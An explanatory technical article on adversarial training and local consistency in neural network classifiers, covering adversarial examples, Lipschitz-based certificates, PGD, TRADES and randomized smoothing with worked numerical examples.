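# Adversarial training and the assumption that networks should behave consistently near their training data

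## What does it mean for a network to behave consistently near its training data?

Adversarial training is a way of making neural networks harder to fool. Ordinary training rewards a network for the right answer on each example in a dataset. Adversarial training also searches for small changes to each example that push the network towards a wrong answer, and trains on the changed examples. It began with image classifiers, after researchers found in 2013 that changes too small for a person to see could turn a correct label into a wrong one. It has since spread to language models, where it is meant to protect against prompts that draw out text the developers trained the model to refuse. In both settings, the method assumes that a network that gives steady answers in a small region around each training example will also withstand the worst inputs an opponent can devise. How far that assumption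 holds is in dispute, and the dispute is partly about what "steady" and "small region" mean.

### Classifiers, balls and steepness

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one score for each possible class. The input is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses of an image. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. The margin at x is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, so it is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Training lowers a related quantity, the loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so a confident right answer has a loss near zero.

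A perturbation δ is a change added to an input x, giving x + δ. Calling δ small requires a norm, a rule for measuring its length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. The ball of radius ε around x, also called the neighbourhood of x, contains every point within distance ε of x under the stated norm. A network is locally consistent at x if its output stays the same, or nearly so, throughout that ball. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. A threat model states which alterations the attacker may make, which for images are usually those that stay within a ball around the original input.

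The local Lipschitz constant is the largest change in the network's output per unit change in input within the ball. It is the largest value of ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖ over all pairs of distinct points u and v in the ball.

Suppose an image has a single pixel with brightness 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.03, so the ball is the interval from 0.47 to 0.53. Suppose also that there are two classes and the margin at the centre is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for the correct class and a loss of 0.13. If the margin can change by at most 10 per unit of brightness, it stays at least 1.7 throughout the interval, and the predicted label cannot change. If it can change by 100 per unit, it may fall by as much as 3, to −1, and the label may flip. The loss at the training point is 0.13 in both cases. A theorem in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based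 Sample Selection* (2026) shows more generally that a classifier can have a large margin and a tiny loss at a point and still have an enormous local Lipschitz constant there.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which it classifies every point in the surrounding ball correctly. Researchers can't check every point, so they run strong attacks and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. The two measures can differ greatly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a conventionally trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its robust accuracy is 0% under attacks that may change each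 colour value by at most 8/255.

### What people had taken for granted

That result would have surprised most of the field in 2012, because nearly all machine learning relies on some form of local consistency. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists smoothness first among the general assumptions about the world that help a machine learn, meaning that if x ≈ y, then generally f(x) ≈ f(y). Kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with stored training examples, have this assumption built in. With the common Gaussian kernel, each example's influence fades with distance, so two neighbouring inputs give almost the same weight to each example and get almost the same answer.

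Bengio and colleagues thought this assumption useful but far too weak. A method that only interpolates between neighbours needs examples for every rise and dip of the function it is learning, and the number of rises and dips can grow exponentially with the number of factors underlying the data. Deep networks promised to avoid this problem because their internal features apply to many inputs that are far apart, so what a network learns in one region can help it in another where it has seen no examples.

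A network generalises non-locally when it gives the same label to related inputs that lie far apart, such as photographs of one car from the front and from the side, which differ greatly pixel by pixel. Local consistency, by contrast, means that the network gives a high probability to the correct class for every sufficiently small perturbation of a training example. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) observed that arguments for non-local generalisation silently assumed local consistency. The paper found that deep networks violate this assumption, even though it seems obvious for images, since an invisible change does not turn a car into something else.

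Given an image and a wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation, in the ℓ2 norm, that makes the network output that label while keeping all pixels within their valid range. Solving this problem exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss measured against the wrong label. They tuned the weight to get the smallest perturbation that still produced the wrong label.

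The search succeeded on every image tried, for several quite different networks, including AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet photograph-recognition contest the year before. The average distortion over 64 images (the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1) was about 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in the printed examples an ostrich.

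The perturbations also affected networks other than the ones they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues split the training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks of the same shape on each. Perturbations made for the first network produced an error rate of only 5.9% on the second. When scaled up to a distortion of 0.1, they produced an error rate of 43%, while random noise of the same size produced 2.7%. Transfer was far from complete, but these results showed that the vulnerability could not come entirely from the chance details of one training run.

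A comparison with random noise best explains why the problem had gone unnoticed. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits, whose pixels run from 0 to 1, hard for a person to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. It classified none of the adversarial digits correctly, which was guaranteed because they were constructed to be misclassified. The discovery was that their distortion of about 0.06, some sixteen times smaller than the noise, could do far more damage.

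Szegedy and colleagues also computed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of AlexNet's layers, which limit how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. The bounds ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth. Across eight layers, factors of this size multiply to allow a magnification in the hundreds of thousands. That is compatible with adversarial examples but does not prove they exist, because the true magnification could be much smaller. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the product of layer constants is the simplest upper bound for a network and a very loose one. A small bound would have ruled adversarial examples out.

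### Why random noise hides the problem

A linear score is enough to show the difference between noise and a chosen perturbation. Let the score be w·x, the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. Adding a perturbation δ to the input shifts the score by w·δ. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. Suppose some weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01, and the perturbation moves each input by 8/255, about 0.031.

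An attacker who knows the weights raises each input whose weight is positive and lowers each input whose weight is negative. Every term then pushes the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Now let a coin decide the direction for each input. The terms mostly cancel, the average shift is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

Both perturbations change every input by the same amount and lie in the same ℓ∞ ball. They differ only in how their signs line up, which makes the attacker's effect on the score √3,072, or about 55, times larger than the typical effect of random signs. If the label flips once the score has moved by 0.5, the attacker moves the score well past that point, while random signs would have to produce a change about 29 standard deviations from the mean. A tester could therefore draw random perturbations for years, see the same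 label every time, and wrongly conclude that the network was consistent throughout the ball.

Deep networks are not linear, but the boundary between two classes may still be fairly flat near a given image, which is enough for the argument to hold. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analysed this case for the ℓ2 norm. The worst-case perturbation points directly towards the boundary. A random perturbation in d dimensions runs mostly parallel to the boundary, with only about 1/√d of its length directed towards it, so it has to be about √d times as long to cross. This factor is roughly 400 for ImageNet photographs and 28 for MNIST, which agrees in order of magnitude with the 2013 result on half-legible digits. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, later extended the analysis to other kinds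 of noise.

Fawzi and colleagues also analyzed intermediate cases, in which the attacker can pick the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The required length is about √(d/m) times the worst-case minimum. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the minimum, which may still be invisible on a photograph. They checked the formula on four networks, for subspaces ranging from the full space down to a hundredth of its dimensions, and the measured lengths averaged within 10% of the prediction. The smallest subspaces in those tests still had far more dimensions than a single random direction, for which the constants in the theory are also much looser. The proof requires boundaries with little curvature. The evidence that networks meet this condition was mainly plots of two-dimensional slices,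 in which the boundaries looked flat except where several classes met.

Training on random noise works poorly for the same reason that testing with it does. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained digit classifiers on images with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, then attacked them with chosen perturbations of the same maximum size. The networks trained on two kinds of noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained on clean digits.

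### Are networks too linear?

Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the input space, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals, and that extreme non-linearity makes these pockets possible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can shift the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each input stays the same size. Designers build modern networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, but on this account the same near-linearity makes them vulnerable to many small changes.

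The theory was easy to test. If a network is close to linear around x, one step along the sign of the loss gradient should cause most of the errors that a long search could. The digit experiment used that single step as its attack, and the network got 89.4% of the digits wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that the wrong answers persisted over long stretches of the line in that direction, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. The theory would help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If a broad range of directions causes errors, and networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, a direction that causes errors in one will often cause them in another.

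Tanay and Griffin (2016) later challenged the theory in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They objected that the ordinary score w·x also grows with the number of inputs, so the effect of the perturbation need not grow relative to it. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size, the change needed to fool the classifier was just as visible at the larger size. They also constructed two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. They argue that adversarial examples arise when the classifier's boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies close to the data.

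Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested linearity in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are piecewise linear, and they devised a way to find every linear piece along the line from an image to its adversarial counterpart. This line crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction did, and the gradient at the starting image was off by more than 250% on average along it. Strict local linearity therefore does not accurately describe these networks. The arithmetic of aligned signs still holds, because a step can go in a harmful direction even if the slope changes. The √d gap also still holds, because it depends on the shape of the boundary and not on the scores.

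Newer work offers other explanations for adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes it to networks representing more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap, so that changing one affects others. In small synthetic models, the share of attacks that transferred between two networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features became more similar. Salvatore and colleagues propose that the set of images a standard network confidently assigns to one class extends through nearly all 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 space, while natural images of that class occupy about 20. As a result, they suggest, the set passes close to every other image. They also review rival explanations and find no consensus among researchers.

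The architecture of a deep network doesn't make the inconsistency unavoidable, though. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate, as closely as desired, a function that is constant around each training point but gives different points different answers, which a linear model cannot do. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, because the loss depends only on the network's output at the training examples themselves and doesn't increase if the answer changes a tiny distance away.

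## Why is consistency near the data taken as a proxy for worst-case robustness?

Ideally, training would penalise a network for every wrong answer an attacker could draw from it, but there are too many inputs to check. The 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, at 256 levels each, allow about 10^7,398 images. Nearly all of them look like static and have no right answer. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because it can easily miss the worst case.

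A ball around a training example is much easier to work with than the set of all possible inputs. The example already has a label, and if the ball is small enough, that label is correct for every point in it. The ball still contains far too many points to check one by one, since changing each colour value by up to 8 levels gives about 10^3,780 images. But the gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a computer can use it to search for a point with high loss instead of trying points at random.

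*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines robustness by how a network behaves near its data. Each example has a set of allowed perturbations, and the network must have a low loss at the worst point in that set. For images, the set is an ℓ∞ ball, which roughly captures which pictures look alike to a person. A network that meets this definition resists every attack that stays inside the set, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Earlier defences had mostly targeted particular attacks, and new attacks kept defeating them.

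### Two sources of robust error

Robust error is one minus robust accuracy. An input can count towards it in two ways. The network may get the unaltered input wrong, in which case the attacker has nothing to do. Or the network may get the input right while a decision boundary, where the top two scores tie, passes within ε of it, so that some perturbation in the ball carries the input across. No input belongs to both groups, so the shares add up:

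robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

Ordinary error is one minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced this split for two classes in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) and used it to design a training loss called TRADES.

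The conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy has an ordinary error of 5.22% and a boundary error of 94.78%, because every image it classified correctly was within 8/255 of a decision boundary. Ordinary training reduces only the ordinary error. Training for local consistency can reduce the boundary error by pushing the decision boundary away from the data.

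*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same structure for any number of classes. An example is robust if the network classifies it correctly and the prediction is stable, meaning the same throughout the ball. Wrong predictions can also be stable, so stability measures consistency alone. Wu and colleagues trained networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and measured accuracy and stability separately. Wider networks classified more unaltered images correctly but were less stable, two opposing trends that robust accuracy alone would not show. The widest network had slightly lower robust accuracy than one half as wide.

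### From slope and margin to a guaranteed radius

Consistency becomes a guarantee once someone knows how fast the scores can change. Suppose that each class score has a local Lipschitz constant of at most L around an input x, and that the margin at x is m. If the input moves a distance r, the score of the correct class falls by at most Lr, and the score of any other class rises by at most Lr. The margin therefore shrinks by at most 2Lr, and the prediction cannot change as long as

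r < m / (2L).

With m = 2 and L = 10, the guaranteed radius m/(2L) is 0.1. A ball with ε = 0.03 fits inside it, and the margin throughout that ball is at least 2 − 20 × 0.03 = 1.4. If L is 100, the guaranteed radius is only 0.01, which is smaller than the ball. The predicted label might still stay the same out to 0.03, because the guaranteed radius is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary and may be far below it.

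Training on the worst point in a ball favours flat networks. With the same numbers and two classes, the loss at the centre is 0.13 whatever the value of L. If L is 10, the loss anywhere in the ball is at most 0.22. If L is 100, the margin could fall to −4 and the loss could reach 4.02. Because the loss at the centre is the same for both networks, only training on the worst point can favour the flatter one. Wu and colleagues state more generally that the loss can rise within the ball by at most ε times its own local Lipschitz constant. That constant depends in turn on the network. *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti, 2020) bounds the loss's worst-case sensitivity by the steepness of the loss function multiplied by the steepness of the network.

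Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantees of this kind for individual inputs. They bound the slope of the difference between two scores instead of the slope of each score. This can only enlarge the radius, because two scores that rise together leave the margin unchanged. Their proof adds up the slope of the difference along the straight line from x to x + δ, so the whole line must lie inside the ball around x where the bound holds. They therefore cap the guaranteed radius at the radius of that ball. If L = 10 is known to hold only out to 0.03, the guarantee in the example stops at 0.03 instead of 0.1.

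Hein and Andriushchenko assumed that the scores are smooth. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) assumes only that they have a finite Lipschitz constant, so its result also covers piecewise linear networks. For the ℓ2 norm, *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses a single constant L for the whole list of scores and obtains a radius of m/(√2·L).

A Lipschitz constant for the entire input space would also give a guarantee, but usually a weak one. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant across large regions and changes sharply between them. These sharp changes determine the global constant, so the guarantee is weak even for inputs far from any of them. In their experiments with kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, local bounds on the Lipschitz constant were up to eight times smaller than global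 ones.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each step of such a calculation loosens the resulting guarantee. For a network with no special training, the upper bound they could compute was about 40 times the estimated global constant, which was only 1.13 times the local one. The smallest damaging perturbation an attack found was 1.82 times as large as the margin divided by the local slope. These figures are rough because the constants were estimated from the steepest slopes a search found, and the true constants may be larger. Even so, they suggest that dividing the margin by the local slope comes fairly close to the real distance to the boundary, and that the main obstacle is computing the slope with certainty.

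Verifying that a large network is consistent throughout a ball is hard. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that deciding this exactly is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They also stress that robustness and provable robustness are separate properties. An adversarially trained network may resist every known attack without any proof that it is robust. For a linear classifier, the exact radius of robustness can be proved for every input, but that radius is tiny if the classifier's margins are small.

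### Consistent but wrong, confident but unstable

A classifier that gives every input the same label has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and it is perfectly consistent in balls of every size, but it is useless. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which such a classifier has the lowest possible robust error. Their inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The classifier that labels every point correctly has an ordinary error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that labels every point positive has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50%.

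Real training methods can also push networks toward constant functions. Tsuzuku and colleagues train networks to have a guaranteed radius of a chosen size, and they point out that constant functions become the best solution when that size is extremely large. Wu and colleagues observe that an untrained network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, and that learning to tell images apart reduces this stability. Krishnan and colleagues prove that some steepness is unavoidable, since any given level of performance requires a minimum Lipschitz constant that depends only on the loss function and the data.

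A network therefore has to be correct at the centre of the ball, x, as well as consistent within it, and a certificate guarantees only the consistency. Brau and colleagues note that if a network is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the ball.

A confident answer can also be unstable. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* proves this with a simple construction. Let the correct class's score be A − nt, where t is the distance moved from the training point in one particular direction, and let the other class's score be 0. At the training point t is 0, so the margin is A and the loss is log(1 + e^−A), regardless of the slope n. But the label flips at a distance of A/n, which shrinks as n grows. With A = 10 and n = 10,000, the loss is about 0.00005 and the label flips at a distance of 0.001.

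Ordinary training can reward a change that adds no stability. Multiplying every score in a network by ten makes the margin m and the slope L ten times larger, so the radius m/(2L) stays the same. No label changes, but the loss on every correctly classified example falls.

Brau and colleagues plot an example for one CIFAR-10 image. The margin of a standard network, ResNet-56, falls from 10.2 at the image to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A second network, whose layers keep its Lipschitz constant at or below 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34 by the √2 formula. Although this margin is about a thirtieth of ResNet-56's, the second network's prediction is guaranteed not to change within a distance more than three times as large as the one at which ResNet-56's margin reaches zero.

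Margins could still be useful if they ranked inputs correctly by distance from the decision boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a model margin-consistent if inputs with larger margins always lie farther from the boundary, and measures how nearly this holds with a rank correlation. Under the theorem, an individual network can have this property but need not, so researchers have to check for it.

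*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training* gives some reason for doubt. To save computation, it attacks only part of each batch of training images, and it compares ways of choosing that part. On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the images attacked, choosing by margin gave a robust accuracy of 31.9%, no better than choosing at random. Choosing the images whose scores changed most under flips, crops and similar alterations gave 38.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, random choice gave 10.2%, choosing by margin 12.8%, and choosing by change in scores 18.3%. Flips and crops usually move an image far outside a ball of radius 8/255, so the change in scores is at best an indirect measure of local slope.

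### A guarantee from averaging over noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get around the problem of computing L by replacing the classifier. They start with any base classifier f and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to these noisy copies. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

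R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. If σ is 0.25 and f gives one label to 97.7% of the noisy copies and a second label to the other 2.3%, then R is 0.5.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving the input by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The attacker does best if f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, because the move then carries as many copies as possible to the wrong side. That boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, so the leading label keeps its majority until the length of δ reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other classifier with the same p_A withstands a move at least this large, so the result needs no assumptions about f. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is the largest that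 p_A and p_B alone can guarantee.

Brau and colleagues show that this is the margin and Lipschitz certificate in another form. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of each class gives a score whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ, however steep f is. Substituting L = 1/σ into m/(2L) then gives exactly the radius R.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may still have an adversarial example extremely close to x, and random noise remains a poor way to find it. The guarantee also covers an ℓ2 ball that is small by some standards. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every colour value of a 224 × 224 photograph by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 12, far outside a ball of radius 0.5.

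A certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which kept the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.1% and took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this error rate is too high for security-critical uses. In everyday use, the smoothed classifier takes far fewer samples and returns no answer when the vote is close. An attacker can make this happen often by finding a perturbation inside the certified radius that nearly ties the vote.

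The theorem holds for any base classifier f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images consistently. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply when f has trained only on clean images. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier was both correct and certified within a radius of 0.5 on 49% of images, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, the best version was correct and certified on 12% of images, with a clean accuracy of 44%.

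### What the proxy needs

Adversarial training gives no such guarantee. It lowers the loss at the damaging points that a search finds around training examples. For this to produce robustness against real attackers, four conditions have to hold:

1. The right answer is the same throughout the ball.
2. The search finds the worst point in the ball, or one nearly as bad.
3. Consistency around training examples extends to examples the network has not seen.
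4. Real attacks stay inside the neighbourhood.

If the right answer changes inside the ball, as it does in the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, training for consistency trains the network to make mistakes. Hein and Andriushchenko reached this limit with some of their more robust classifiers, which changed their answer only after perturbations so large that the image belonged to another class. Requiring consistency any farther out would have made those classifiers worse.

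The quality of the search matters because the network learns only from the points the search finds. Brau and colleagues point out that an imperfect search gives only a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, so training can lower this bound while a worse point remains. Mądry and colleagues tested their gradient search by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

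Even a perfect search covers only the balls around the images it is run on. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and with ε at 8/255 the balls around them contain at most about 10^3,785 of the 10^7,398 possible images. An attacker normally starts from a new image, and neither the certificate nor the training loss at the training images determines how sharply the network's output changes near the new one.

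Attackers may also make changes that fall outside the ball, such as the rotations, shifts and deformations that Zhang and colleagues mention. These can leave a picture recognisable while changing most of its pixels by more than ε. *Is Certifying ℓ_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) acknowledges that critics have repeatedly objected to threat models based on ℓ_p norms, the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) accepts that robustness inside such a ball does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. It still defends using the ball, arguing that a network that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

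## How does adversarial training make a network consistent in input space?

Mądry and colleagues turn their definition of robustness into a single training objective:

min over θ of the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ denotes the network's weights, ℓ is the loss, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, usually the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked examples. Mądry and colleagues trace min-max problems of this form to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in 1939 and 1945.

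### One training step

Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step on an image goes as follows:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ from the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ, and move every coordinate of δ by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip any coordinate of δ that has left the interval from −ε to ε back to the nearest end. This is the projection.
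4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the final x + δ, and move the weights a little way against it.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + δ)), −ε, ε).

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of size 2/255. They used only one random start per image because they would draw a new one on the next pass through the dataset. Each inner step requires a gradient computation, so the method takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

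The weight update treats δ as fixed, although the worst δ changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact, moving the weights against the gradient at the worst δ still lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds here, because common networks are not smooth everywhere and the search for the worst δ is approximate. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training.

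A classifier with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let its weights be (2, −1), so that the score is 2x₁ − x₂, and let a positive score mean the positive class. At the input (0.5, 0.2) the score is 0.8. The probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 0.690, and if that class is correct the loss is 0.371. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

−(1 − 0.690) × (2, −1) = (−0.620, 0.310),

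so the loss rises when the first input falls and the second grows.

With ε = 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and a random start of δ = (0.03, −0.06), the first two steps lead to (−0.02, −0.01) and (−0.07, 0.04). The third leads to (−0.12, 0.09), which the projection clips to (−0.10, 0.09), and the fourth ends at (−0.10, 0.10). The attacked input is (0.4, 0.3), the score has fallen to 0.5, and the loss has risen to 0.474. Because the score is linear, this corner is the worst point in the ball, and any other start would have led to it.

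The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked input is (−0.151, −0.113). With a learning rate of 1, the weights become (2.151, −0.887), and the lowest score in the ball rises from 0.5 to 0.594. An ordinary update at the unaltered input would give weights of (2.155, −0.938) and a lowest score of 0.581. The attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum grows from 3 to 3.04 under the adversarial update and to 3.09 under the ordinary one, so the adversarial update raises the score with a smaller increase in slope.

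### Agreement with the label or with the centre

The loss of Mądry and colleagues compares the output at the worst point with the correct label. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from their division of robust error into ordinary and boundary error, handles correctness and consistency in separate terms:

ℓ(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ in the ball of ℓ(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term is the ordinary loss at the centre. The second is the largest disagreement between the network's output at the centre and its output anywhere else in the ball, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The inner search has to start slightly off centre, at x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, because the disagreement is at its minimum at x, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction to follow.

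The second term doesn't contain the label y, so it can also use images that nobody has labelled. An older method had this aim from the start. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, proposed choosing perturbations by their effect on the network's own predictions. The fuller version by Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, adds this term to the ordinary loss, averaged over labelled and unlabelled inputs:

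max over r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of D( p(x; θ̂), p(x + r; θ) ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of class probabilities differs from another. θ̂ denotes the current weights, treated as constant during the update. The prediction at the centre therefore stands in for a label, which is why the method is called "virtual". TRADES, by contrast, lets the weight update change the outputs at both points.

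Miyato and colleagues also search for the worst direction differently. When r is small, D is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of D's second derivatives, so the worst direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. They find it by power iteration, which starts from a random direction d and repeatedly replaces d with Hd, rescaled to unit length. Each round increases the share of d that lies along that eigenvector. Computing Hd requires only a gradient measured a tiny distance along d, not the full matrix H. One round was enough in their experiments.

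The goal was better generalisation, and adversarial perturbations gave much better results than random ones. On CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled images, the error on unaltered test images was 14.87%, compared with 18.56% when the same kind of network was trained to give consistent outputs under random perturbations. The choice of direction therefore affects accuracy on ordinary images, though these results don't measure resistance to an attacker.

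The two-input classifier shows how much it can matter whether a loss compares the prediction at the worst point with the label or with the prediction at the centre. The probability of the positive class is 0.690 at the centre and 0.622 at the worst point, a KL divergence of about 0.01. The loss of Mądry and colleagues is 0.474 if the correct class is positive but 1.387 if it is negative, because the attacker then pushes the score up to 1.1. The KL divergence is the same whichever label is correct, so in TRADES and virtual adversarial training the ordinary loss has to correct an answer that is wrong throughout the ball.

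### Penalising steepness and curvature

Another family of methods penalises a network directly for changing too quickly near the data. The most direct version uses the Jacobian J, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and minimises

ℓ(x) + λ‖J(x)‖²,

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries. (From here on, ℓ(x) is short for the loss at x with its correct label.) Computing the full Jacobian is expensive. Miyato and colleagues describe an early attempt, Gu and Rigazio's deep contractive network, which replaced it with a sum over adjacent layers and did not reduce test error significantly.

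A penalty on the gradient of the loss has a closer connection to adversarial training. When ε is small and the loss is smooth, a perturbation changes the loss by about δ·∇ℓ(x). The worst δ in an ℓ∞ ball sets every coordinate to ε or −ε to match the sign of the gradient, which gives

max over δ of ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. For small balls, adversarial training is therefore approximately ordinary training with a penalty on the gradient. In the two-input example, the formula predicts a worst-case loss of 0.371 + 0.1 × 0.930 = 0.464, and the true value is 0.474. With ε = 0.01 the error shrinks from 0.01 to about 0.0001, because it grows with the square of ε.

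For deep networks and balls of the usual size, the approximation can fail badly. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the failure by the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line prediction:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

The loss can then change within the ball by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ. A gradient penalty reduces the first term but does not limit γ. When Zhang and colleagues tested such a penalty on CIFAR-10, the network classified 95.34% of unaltered images correctly but none after a 20-step PGD attack.

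The distance an input must move before its label flips depends on the loss's curvature, the rate at which its slope changes, as well as its slope. Suppose the loss along some line starts with slope g and curvature ν, and the label flips once the loss has risen by c. The label then flips at the distance r where gr + ½νr² = c. With g = 1 and c = 1, that distance is 1 if the curvature is zero and 0.5 if it is 4, even though the starting slope is the same.

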